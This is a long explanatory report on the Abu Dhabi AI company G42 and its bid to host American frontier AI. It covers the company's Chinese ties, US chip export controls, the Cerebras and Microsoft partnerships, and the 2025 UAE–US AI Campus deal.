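# G42 and the UAE's bid to host American frontier AI

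## Who is making the offer, and what G42 had built by 2023

G42 is an artificial intelligence company in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It and the Emirati government are offering the United States a trade in which the UAE supplies energy, land and capital for some of the world's largest data centres, and American companies supply the chips and AI models that run in them. The trade requires the United States to trust G42 with technology that Washington wants to keep from China, and in 2023 senior American officials had serious doubts about doing so.

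Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the central figure on the Emirati side, is the UAE's national security adviser, a younger brother of its president and the chairman of G42. In 2023 he also chaired two of Abu Dhabi's state funds, ADQ and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, according to The Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations*. Gordon (2023), in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, describes him as G42's controlling shareholder. A promise from G42 is therefore close to a promise from the Emirati security establishment. Tahnoon has the power to keep such a promise, and few people inside the country can check whether he has.

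Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, is a native of China who studied in the United States and later gave up American citizenship for Emirati citizenship. Before moving to the Gulf, he was chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, a Virginia software company, according to a LinkedIn profile cited by The Wire China. Tahnoon founded G42 in 2018, and its outside investors include the Emirati state fund Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. The group works in health care, genomics, mapping and police technology, but the units most relevant to the offer to host American AI are Core42, which sells cloud computing and AI services, and Khazna, which builds and runs data centres. Tahnoon also chairs MGX, a separate Abu Dhabi company founded in 2024 that invests in AI companies and infrastructure.

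### Chips, weights and three ways to lose them

Training a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time, such as the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) takes many thousands of specialised chips, most of them made by the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts who may buy these chips, and for many destinations the seller needs an export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given foreign buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issues these licences. In August 2023 Washington extended its chip restrictions to some Middle Eastern countries, out of concern that China could obtain the chips through third countries or use them there, according to The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*. Two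 months later BIS announced updated licensing requirements for a group of countries that includes the UAE.

Washington also worries about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. The leading American laboratories keep the weights of their best models secret and let others use the models only through their own services. But a data centre that runs a model has to hold a copy of its weights, so OpenAI's weights would have to be in Abu Dhabi for its models to run there.

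Diversion means passing controlled chips or technology to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. A data centre owner might resell chips through a shell company or ship them on to China. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so an inspector who can enter the building can count them.

Counting chips does not stop a barred user from renting time on them over a network while every chip stays in its rack. The main defence is know-your-customer checks, in which a data centre operator establishes who its customers are and what they run. The effectiveness of these checks depends on the operator's willingness to find out who is behind a front company and to turn away business.

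Theft of weights leaves even less of a trace, because an intruder or insider copies the file and the original stays where it was. Nobody can recall the copy once it has left. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### Condor Galaxy

By the time these worries became public, G42 already had a large American computing project, with most of the hardware in the United States. On 20 July 2023, G42 and Cerebras, a chip company in Sunnyvale, California, announced plans for Condor Galaxy, a network of nine supercomputers (Cerebras, 2023).

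Cerebras builds its machines around a single chip that takes up nearly all of a wafer, the thin disc of silicon that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. The current version has 46,225 square millimetres of silicon and 900,000 cores, the small units that do the arithmetic. Nvidia's B200 package has about 1,600 square millimetres, according to Cerebras's share prospectus (Cerebras, 2026), so the Cerebras chip is nearly thirty times larger.

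The chip's size matters because training and running a model both require a huge number of fairly simple calculations, whose results have to move constantly to and from memory and between cores, as Cerebras explained in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), a draft prospectus. In a cluster of Nvidia chips, much of that traffic runs between chips over links that are far slower than the wiring inside a chip. A large model also does not fit on one Nvidia chip, so engineers have to split it across many chips and synchronize them. On a wafer-sized chip, far more of the traffic stays inside the chip. Cerebras then joins its systems by data parallelism, in which each system trains a copy of the same model on a different slice of the data and the systems combine their corrections to it.

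Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, said that distributing one model over thousands of Nvidia-style chips takes dozens of specialists several months, while one person can set up a model on Condor Galaxy in minutes. But he was selling a rival product, and the frontier laboratories had long since learned to manage their clusters. Cerebras's processor also fills a whole wafer, so a speck of dust that would ruin only one of many small chips can damage the entire processor. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* calls the difficulty of making such chips a major weakness, which Cerebras offsets with spare cores and memory cells.

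Condor Galaxy 1 links 64 of these systems, with a total of 54 million cores. Cerebras rated it at 4 exaflops, or four billion billion operations a second, at 16-bit precision. This figure is not comparable with the usual rankings of scientific supercomputers, which are based on much more demanding operations on 64-bit numbers. Nine such machines would give the announced total of 36 exaflops.

Accounts of the price differ. Gordon put the cost of the supercomputer at about $100 million. Shilov (2023), in *Cerebras to Enable 'Condor Galaxy' Network of AI Supercomputers*, gave a total of more than $900 million for all nine, or about the same per machine. But *AI Chip Challenger Gains Traction* reported that the $100 million contract covered the first three. Cerebras's later revenue fits a price of $100 million per machine better. G42 accounted for $65.4 million of it in 2023 and about $247 million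 in 2024, which together roughly equal the price of three machines at that rate, though these sums include support services and possibly other equipment.

Condor Galaxy 1 stands in a commercial data centre in Santa Clara, California. Cerebras operates it under American law, which the company described in 2023 as a way to keep adversary states from using it. The announcement does not name an owner, but Cerebras has since described systems "sold to our strategic partners G42 and MBZUAI", so G42 appears to be the buyer and Cerebras the operator. Industry Today's *Cerebras and G42 Complete 4 exaFLOP AI Supercomputer* reports that the second machine, also of 4 exaflops, brought the network to 8. In March 2024 Cerebras (2024) announced that a third was being built, with a newer chip and 8 exaflops for the same power and cost. The partners planned these three for the United States, and Shilov reported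 that the other six would go to sites around the world.

Diversion was hardly an issue under this arrangement, because the chips stayed in the United States and G42 used them remotely. The open questions were which customers G42 would let use the machines, since the partners sold time on Condor Galaxy 1 as a cloud service, and where the resulting models would go. The models G42 named were modest. Jais, a bilingual Arabic and English model, came in versions with 13 billion and 30 billion parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. G42 and its partners also released Jais for anyone to download, so theft of its weights was not a concern.

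### The Cerebras partnership after 2023

G42 supplied 83 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2023 and 87 percent in the first half of 2024, according to The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer*. Abu Dhabi's share of revenue was about the same in 2025, at 86 percent, but most of it no longer came from G42. By Cerebras's own figures, G42's share fell from 85 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025, while another 62 percent in 2025 came from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), an Abu Dhabi university that is G42's research partner. Cerebras treats G42 and the university as related parties under American accounting rules.

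G42 also wanted to own part of its supplier, Cerebras. It had bought a 1 percent stake through an affiliate for $40 million in 2021. In May 2024 it agreed to buy 22.9 million more shares for $335 million, with an option to buy further shares at a discount if it bought at least $500 million of additional products and services. Two months later the companies notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government panel that reviews foreign stakes in American companies for national security risks. In September they switched the purchase to non-voting shares and argued that these needed no review. GovConWire (2024), citing a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, wrote that the review would probably delay Cerebras's stock market listing. According to EnterpriseAM, the reviewers were weighing G42's past ties with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

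On 31 March 2025 Cerebras said that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, and Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) reported this as American approval. But according to the prospectus Cerebras published a year later, the committee never ruled on the purchase. It let the two companies withdraw their notice because they had agreed in principle to take G42 out of the share agreement and to remove the commitments on price and volume from their commercial contract. The companies did not sign the required new agreement for non-voting shares by the 15 April deadline, and they later cancelled both the option and the commercial contract.

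Cerebras withdrew its planned listing in October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion privately, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025). In December G42 was missing from Cerebras's list of investors, which Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) treated as a divestment.

That same month, Cerebras gave G42 a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for 1.86 million non-voting shares at one cent each. G42 used it in January 2026 and used a second one, for 1.66 million shares, in April. G42 paid about $35,000 for the two holdings, which were worth about $650 million at the $185 a share that investors paid when Cerebras listed in May 2026. Cerebras accounts for the first warrant as a reduction in its revenue from G42 over the coming years, so it is best understood as a discount on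 future purchases. G42 ended up with a non-voting stake of between 1 and 2 percent, which is roughly the form of ownership that the review had pushed the companies towards.

The hardware is moving closer to G42. Semafor reported that Cerebras planned to install up to 40 megawatts of computing power in Abu Dhabi, and *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) reported an agreement under which G42 would deploy a Cerebras supercomputer in India. Cerebras holds export licences for G42 and MBZUAI that cover two generations of its systems and one still to come. The licences require both seller and customer to take security measures against diversion and misuse, and BIS can revoke them if either side fails to do so. Diversion becomes a real risk once the machines are in Abu Dhabi, whereas keeping them in California had largely ruled it out.

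### G42's Chinese ties in 2023

In the year that G42 ordered its first Condor Galaxy machine, it was also deeply involved with Chinese companies. The Wire China used company registers, investment databases and press releases to identify two G42 subsidiaries in China, one in Shanghai and one in Beijing. Zhang Xiaoping, G42's chief investment officer, ran both. He had previously been chief operating officer of Yitu, an AI company that Washington sanctioned in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs. G42's $10 billion technology fund had an office in Shanghai and took a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, during 2023.

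In 2017, before G42 existed, Xiao was running an Emirati company called Pegasus (unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name), which agreed with Huawei to develop technology for smart cities and public safety. G42 later built part of its own computing infrastructure with Chinese equipment. American officials named Huawei as a supplier, and Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, came close to confirming it when he spoke of moving away from a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware". Fortune (2023) reported in December that G42 was dropping its Chinese hardware suppliers.

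In health care, G42's partner was BGI, a Chinese genomics company, with which it announced a joint Covid testing laboratory in 2020. *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (Cruz, 2024), a summary of a New York Times article with the same title, reports that the Emirati government donated tens of thousands of the tests to Nevada. Federal officials warned the state not to distribute them because they feared that the Chinese government might use the samples to gather Americans' genetic data. The US government put three BGI units under trade restrictions in March 2023. The warning does not prove that China had such a plan, but it shows that American officials had been suspicious of G42's partners for at least three years by then.

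The links to DarkMatter and ToTok raise a different concern, mainly about how companies around Tahnoon and Xiao have treated private data. DarkMatter was an Emirati surveillance company and the parent of Pegasus. Reuters found that former US intelligence officers had worked for DarkMatter on a surveillance system, which the Emirati government's critics later became targets of. ToTok was a messaging app. A New York Times investigation concluded that the Emirati government used it to spy on millions of phones. Pax AI, another company that Xiao had run, held ToTok's data. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, said that G42 appeared to have absorbed staff and assets of a Chinese chat app, YeeCall, to create ToTok. Marczak was inferring this from outside the company, but ToTok's executives had said that they used YeeCall's technology.

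### The New York Times report and Xiao's first answers

All this was awkward for G42's American partners. Microsoft had signed an agreement with the company in April 2023, and OpenAI followed on 18 October. Under the October agreement, G42 would build products on OpenAI's models and provide capacity in Microsoft's data centres to run those models in the region. On 27 November, The New York Times reported that the American government had been privately pressing G42 for months to break with China.

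The central claims came from unnamed officials, who said that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had raised G42's work with Chinese companies when Tahnoon visited. William Burns, the director of the CIA, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had led further talks in Washington and Abu Dhabi. Officials had also discussed possible sanctions against G42, which they feared could pass advanced American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. Two people familiar with the intelligence said that reports also included warnings that the genetic data of millions of people could reach Beijing. The CIA had written a profile of Xiao, but its conclusions remain classified.

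Less of the article came from people speaking on the record. Kathleen Waters, a spokeswoman for the National Security Council, spoke in general terms about China's efforts to acquire sensitive American technology. Al Kaissi said that G42 complied with American rules and had been talking to Microsoft since late 2022 about replacing its infrastructure.

As Cruz and The Decoder relate the article, the officials described a danger and did not point to any particular chip, model or data set that had passed through G42 to China. Their evidence was classified, so no outsider could weigh it. It was enough to send senior officials to Abu Dhabi, which suggests that the government took it seriously, but the same government had a strong interest in pulling G42 away from Chinese suppliers whatever the evidence showed. (A separate allegation, about missile technology, became public only in 2025.)

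Xiao gave his first public answers two days later, at a Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi. He said he had seen the article but had not finished reading it. He confirmed one detail, his change of citizenship, and said he had come to the Emirates almost nine years earlier to answer "a call to action from this nation". He also said that G42 made sure nothing sensitive leaked from its data centre link in the United States, and that when it sent Arabic data to California for training, "there is no data leakage". The Circuit noted that he gave no specifics about the safeguards.

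Those assurances covered information that partners shared with G42, but did not address the officials' fear that G42 itself might pass on American technology. Xiao came closest to addressing it when discussing G42's own customers. Once a client has the data or models, he said, a supplier no longer has "that type of control", and The Circuit quoted him going further: "How they use it, you as a vendor cannot be held accountable." This is a normal position for an ordinary software company, but a difficult one for a company that wants to run American chips on behalf of others, because the defence against remote access is to hold the operator accountable for its customers.

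## Cutting ties with Chinese suppliers and bringing in Microsoft, 2023–2024

Xiao gave a firmer answer about a week after the Fortune conference. He told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out purchases from Huawei and wind down its work with other Chinese partners, because "we cannot work with both sides". Confino (2023), in *‘We cannot work with both sides’*, covered the interview on 7 December 2023, so the pledge dates from that week, although people often date it to 2024. Xiao presented the decision as commercial, saying that G42's American partners wanted caution and that in AI the Chinese companies were "not leaders in this domain".

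The pledge did not satisfy Congress. On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked Raimondo to consider adding G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List. Foreign organisations on this Commerce Department list need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Gallagher wrote that Xiao belonged to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported the Chinese military and human rights abuses. He feared that Huawei could get around American restrictions by using hardware and cloud computing through G42, and that G42's computing power could help BGI exploit Americans' genetic data.

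Gallagher relied on documents he did not identify and on press reports, including the November New York Times article. Most of his letter concerned what G42 could do for its Chinese partners, and he did not describe a particular shipment of American technology to China. The committee's web page, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), accuses a scientist of stealing military-funded research from an American university, whereas Gallagher wrote only that the man did such research while enrolled in a Chinese talent programme.

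G42 replied on 11 January with its *Statement on the New York Times article*, which "categorically" denied the alleged connections to the Chinese government and military. The company added that since 2022 its strategy had been not to engage with Chinese companies in advanced technology. Al Kaissi's account of talks with Microsoft from late 2022 fits that date, but G42's fund bought into ByteDance in 2023, so the strategy cannot have covered investments from the start.

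On 12 February Xiao said that all of G42's Chinese investments were "already divested" and that it no longer needed a physical presence in China, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reported that Gallagher welcomed the news. In a later interview for *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a senior G42 representative said the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in ByteDance, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor in November 2023. Both xFusion and Honor were once part of Huawei. The November date would put the sale before Xiao's pledge and in the same month as the New York Times article.

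### How Washington's demands reached G42

These announcements followed months of private bargaining. Tsai and Chen's *UAE's G42 chooses US over China for Nvidia chips* cited a Bloomberg report that BIS officials had told the Emiratis in summer 2023 to choose a side or see G42 sanctioned. The Wall Street Journal published a much fuller account of the talks in July 2026. According to a summary of it by the Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva, *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*, Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, had put the choice to Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi in spring 2023. When Tahnoon came to the United States in June, officials gave him a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm G42's break with its Chinese partners, and he accepted. Estevez later concluded that G42 was keeping its commitments, but others in the administration doubted it, and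 the White House asked the CIA for its own assessment.

Burns sent Jonny Gannon, a CIA officer for more than two decades, to run the agency's Abu Dhabi station under cover of an embassy post and find out whether Washington could trust Tahnoon and G42. The Emiratis also learned from Gannon what Washington wanted changed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. For more than six months he advised Tahnoon on what G42 had to do, while Xiao promised the Americans access to the company's data centres and staff. When American intelligence contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon hinted at the problem to Xiao or to Emirati officials, and it soon disappeared.

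Those disappearances are hard to interpret. A company that means to comply can use a hint to fix what it missed, but the hint also reveals what the CIA can see, which is useful to a company with something to hide. Either way, American intelligence did find things at odds with Xiao's assurances. But two days after the Journal's report, *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times), argued that the spies had found nothing beyond normal business and that national security was a pretext for unfair competition.

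Gannon presented his conclusions in Washington to Raimondo and Brett McGurk, the White House coordinator for the Middle East. *Deep diplomacy* (Gamie, 2026), an article hostile to Emirati influence in Washington, reports that some American officials thought he had "identified with the other side". After retiring in summer 2025, Gannon arranged meetings between American executives and Emirati security officials and sought G42 as a client. This does not make his assessment wrong, but he had been both assessing G42 and helping it to pass.

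In June 2024 Xiao flew to the United States with Tahnoon on an Emirati royal jet. At Tahnoon's estate in McLean, Virginia, Xiao gave American officials a presentation on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and argued that its work could soon threaten the American lead unless the United States cooperated with G42. The officials argued over the presentation in front of the Emiratis. DeepSeek's success seven months later supported Xiao's warning about Chinese progress, but not his claim that working with G42 was the solution.

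### What G42 scrapped and where its investments went

The evidence that G42 kept its pledge is stronger for hardware than for investments. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including equipment from Huawei. A representative also admitted that a sizable part of it had already lost much of its value, so the break cost G42 less than the figure suggests. Microsoft was not a neutral witness, because it wanted Washington to approve its own business with G42, but its officials said that their staff had visited G42's sites and watched workers remove and discard Huawei equipment.

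The Wall Street Journal, as Gamie relates it, reported a much smaller figure from a G42 presentation, which valued the Huawei equipment the company had removed at $150 million. Both figures could be right if most of the Chinese hardware came from other makers, or if G42 used purchase prices for one and remaining value for the other. Outsiders can't work out from either figure how much Chinese equipment G42 had to begin with. Microsoft could confirm on its visits that G42 was removing equipment, but not that it had removed all of it.

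In July 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that a new Abu Dhabi investment company called Lunate had taken over the management of 42XFund, which held G42's stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com (*Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund*, 2024). The move kept the stakes within Tahnoon's business empire. Lunate is a unit of International Holding Company, a conglomerate that Tahnoon chairs. International Holding Company's majority owner is Royal Group, his private investment firm, which is also G42's parent.

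G42 referred questions to the fund, which did not answer. Lunate declined to comment, and the Emirati government did not respond. In February the fund had told the Financial Times that it had "divested from all its investments in China". That appears to conflict with the fund still having Chinese stakes for Lunate to manage, unless the fund meant the handover to Lunate.

The terms G42 agreed with the Biden administration are secret, so it is unclear whether the transfer broke a promise. Xiao's statement may be true of G42, but it is misleading about the businesses that Tahnoon controls. The CSIS paper describes the transfer as more of a reorganisation than a true divestment. The transfer also does not answer Gallagher's objection that any investment in China helps fund the Chinese state. The shareholdings matter less to the risk of chips being diverted to China, because a passive shareholder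 supplies money and not chips. But they give Tahnoon, who controls G42, a financial reason to stay on good terms with Beijing.

### The Microsoft agreement

On 15 April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The security terms are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between the two companies. They wrote it in consultation with the US and UAE governments and give assurances to both, but the governments did not sign an accord of their own.

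The companies kept the safeguards confidential when they announced the deal, so the known terms come mostly from interviews. G42 must stop using Huawei telecoms equipment, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*. It may not use Microsoft's technology for surveillance and needs permission to share it with other governments or militaries, and Microsoft can audit how G42 uses it. Microsoft executives gave Reuters further details, which appear in Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). G42 must carry out know-your-customer checks and must not let Chinese firms train AI models with Microsoft's technology. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize G42's assets in many countries.

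Because of the arbitration clause, Microsoft would not have to win in an Emirati court against a company chaired by the president's brother, but any penalty would come only after the damage was done. The surveillance ban covers only what G42 gets from Microsoft, not the police technology that G42 builds on other equipment. Microsoft is also the first enforcer of these terms, though it now owns part of G42 and relies on G42's subsidiary Khazna to build its data centres in the UAE.

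The deal's first phase let G42 use and sell services that run on AI chips in Microsoft's own data centre. Raimondo stressed that the deal did not authorise the transfer of chips or models, which would still need government approval. Smith told Reuters that a second phase, which had no firm timetable, could include the export of model weights. He said nobody could yet keep weights encrypted while a model was running, and he thought a technical solution was at least a year away. Microsoft had considered, as one alternative, a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with restricted access.

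Officials who supported the deal valued it mainly as an alternative to Huawei. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called it a positive development for that reason, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024). Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing and doubted that the safeguards would stop Chinese espionage. In July the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party acknowledged the possible benefits but warned of a "backdoor" to China. Microsoft's ability to safeguard the technology was also open to question, because a month before the announcement an American review board had sharply criticised the company over a hack that gave Chinese attackers access to senior officials' data.

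The UAE did not help its case by calling off meetings between G42 and congressional staff in July. In its first remarks afterwards, G42 promised to work with partners "to comply with the highest global standards" (Reuters, *UAE-based G42 working with US to meet AI standards amid China concerns*, 2024).

The United States had approved a sale of Nvidia chips to G42 earlier in the year, including a sizable order of H100s, according to one unnamed person cited in *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (Albergotti, 2024). Other unnamed people described the precautions that had helped persuade Washington. G42 barred Chinese nationals from working in the data centres and kept the computing systems physically separate from the camera and cooling systems. It also watched for surges in computing that might mean a customer was training a dangerously large model, and hired US Defense Department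 contractors to look for weaknesses.

### What visitors saw in October 2024

A group of American technology and security scholars visited the UAE in October 2024, and four of them, from CSIS, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, wrote the CSIS report. They arranged some meetings through their own contacts, and the UAE embassy in Washington suggested others, which they were free to decline. The Emirati government paid for travel and accommodation for some of the group, though not for RAND's participants, and had no say over the text. Gamie lists CSIS among the American think tanks that receive Emirati money. The report discloses who paid for the trip, and its scepticism about Lunate suggests that the hospitality did not decide its conclusions.

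They toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft, and G42 showed them documents listing its controls. Some were standard policies on staff, site and network security. Others, such as inspections and a duty to notify BIS of violations, came from American export licences. G42 had also voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy measures published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That number means little by itself, since the full catalogue has roughly a thousand entries and much depends on how a company carries them out. G42 also described know-your-customer checks, with particular scrutiny of anyone training a frontier model.

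The paper found the security consistent with ordinary commercial practice. It found nothing to contradict G42's claims but could not fully verify them. Commercial data centres mostly guard against criminals and privacy breaches, and the paper left open whether such measures would hold against a state like China. It cited a RAND analysis which found that protecting model weights takes much stronger security than AI companies and cloud providers currently achieve, in the United States as well as the UAE. The UAE raises a further problem that a list of controls cannot solve, because G42 applies the controls and its chairman runs the country's national security apparatus.

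G42 thought it was already doing more than enough. One executive told the visitors that "our costs are too high at the moment due to compliance" and that G42 was losing customers to less strict competitors. The executive wanted Washington to set one standard for companies everywhere.

### The Emirati case, and the limits of the break

Throughout 2024, Emirati leaders assured Washington that they had sided with the United States over China. In June, Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, predicted "complete alignment between the UAE and the U.S." on AI. In October, at the GITEX technology fair in Dubai, Xiao said he understood why a country would want to keep its lead in a new technology. He said the UAE had shown "how transparent we are" and could guarantee the technology's safety on its soil. Another G42 executive privately supported what he called an "N-1" strategy, under which the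 United States would keep the newest chips to itself for a period, such as six months, before exporting them. G42 could accept such a delay because it would still get chips far better than anything China could supply in quantity.

The government had economic reasons to accept such conditions. Its national AI strategy, which the cabinet approved in 2019, projects that AI will add $91 billion to the economy by 2031. Senior strategists told CSIS that they wanted AI to account for 20 percent of the country's non-oil GDP by that year.

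Emirati officials accepted the reasons for export controls but resented how Washington applied them. The UAE was then in country group D:4, the American export category for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, along with Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen. One official objected to being "grouped with our crazy neighbors" and pointed to the UAE's record of cooperation with the United States on space and nuclear energy. Another said the government hesitated to decouple further from China until Washington explained how the UAE could earn a better category. The United States moved the UAE to the favoured group A:5 in July 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

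In the same interviews, officials said the break with China was meant to be partial. One spoke of decoupling in an "isolated part of our economy", and a government strategist called a complete break "anathema". Omran Sharaf, an assistant minister for science and technology, publicly presented this as an advantage in November 2024. He said the countries that best navigate between the United States and China "get the most out of the opportunities", and that others were trying to learn from the Emirati model. China was the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion in non-oil trade in 2023.

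The state-owned telecoms company e& makes it hard to draw a clear line between the Chinese ties that were cut and those that remained. In February 2024, when Xiao declared G42's Chinese investments sold, e& signed a memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that also covered data centres. e& owned 40 percent of Khazna, Microsoft's data centre builder. The CSIS paper reported no Huawei equipment in those buildings, but it advised Washington to ask what the UAE was doing about companies other than G42.

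The commitment also depends on the United States staying ahead in technology. Emirati officials repeatedly told the visitors that the American lead was their main reason for decoupling from China in AI, which matches what Xiao had said in December 2023. Huawei was trying to win them back. It was the top sponsor of the fair where Xiao spoke and, according to a Microsoft representative, was exploiting American delays over chip exports. Microsoft executives argued that once the UAE had built on American cloud systems, the cost of switching would keep it there. The CSIS report questions this argument. G42 has the money and engineers to switch, and it was already buying chips from several makers so that its customers would not depend on any one of them.

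By then G42 was building three data centres for Microsoft with a combined 160 megawatts, enough for roughly 80,000 to 90,000 H100 chips. Its executives told the visitors they thought about 5 gigawatts was possible within the UAE, some thirty times as much, and implied they would look for other partners if Microsoft could not fill the space fast enough. The consultancy PwC has forecast that the UAE will have about 5.4 gigawatts of spare generating capacity in 2030, so 5 gigawatts of data centres would use nearly all of it unless the country built more power stations.

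## The Abu Dhabi campus and the disputes over it, 2025

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have made a 5-gigawatt site in the UAE very hard to fill with chips. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy unlimited AI chips and countries such as China and Russia could buy none, according to Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The Gulf states were in the middle tier, where each country's basic cap through 2027 was about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or newer chips with the same total computing power.

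American companies with approved security could have gone well beyond that cap, because each could have placed up to 7 percent of its computing power in any one middle-tier country. For the largest companies, that probably meant the equivalent of more than 320,000 H100s by 2027, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The rule would therefore have let many chips into the Gulf, but American companies would have controlled most of them.

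It also covered closed weights, which developers keep secret. For the first time, exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to much of the world if the model had taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Openly published weights were exempt.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness* records an earlier complaint by Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, that the rule would have made American companies lose their foreign markets. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said in Riyadh on the day of the withdrawal that Biden's export controls were "never intended to capture friends, allies, strategic partners". G42 still needed licences for chips because the 2023 restrictions remained in force, but no earlier rule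 covered closed model weights.

### How the deal was made

Tahnoon had gone to Washington in March. He met Trump, the commerce and treasury secretaries and many technology executives, including Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison, according to *Sheikh Tahnoon in Washington* (Soliman, 2025). Days later the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is more than twice the UAE's annual GDP, so it is better read as a statement of intent than as a budget.

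On 15 May Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. Tahnoon called the agreement "a testament to the ongoing collaboration between our countries in artificial intelligence". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the main terms. G42 would build 5 gigawatts of data centres on ten square miles, powered by nuclear, solar and gas, and would operate them with American companies. The site would serve users within 3,200 kilometres, where nearly half the world's population lives.

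The two governments reserved the computing power for American hyperscalers (companies such as Microsoft that run very large cloud services) and for "approved cloud service providers". They also promised to strengthen know-your-customer checks. The US Commerce Department did not say who would approve the other providers or whether G42's cloud business, Core42, could be one of them.

In return, the UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It could apparently meet this promise by lending money, without owning the data centres. It also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones.

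Neither the White House nor Commerce mentioned extra chips that day. The figure that dominated the coverage, up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, came from unnamed Reuters sources. Later reports divided it into 400,000 for American companies working in the UAE and 100,000 for G42. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* warned that many crucial details had yet to be announced, or perhaps decided. Maccioni reported that the campus agreement was still not final in October because of American concerns about China. G42 was also still discussing the other 4 gigawatts with American cloud companies.

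Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) argued for the deal in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*. American data centres were running short of electricity, and the Gulf had plenty of power and cheap capital. Huawei could not yet make enough AI chips to export them in quantity, so the United States could win the region's business before China was able to compete. Their argument is stronger for chips that American companies run themselves than for giving G42 100,000 a year of its own.

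### The Regulated Technology Environment

Two weeks after the announcement, Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, described the safeguard in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025). Emirati organisations that receive controlled American technology would have to work within a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of physical and cybersecurity requirements backed by regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments. He said the presence of American companies would add protection.

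Al Otaiba did not name the auditors or promise to publish their findings. The UAE, one of the two supervising governments, employs G42's chairman as its national security adviser, so independent oversight has to come from the Americans and the outside auditors.

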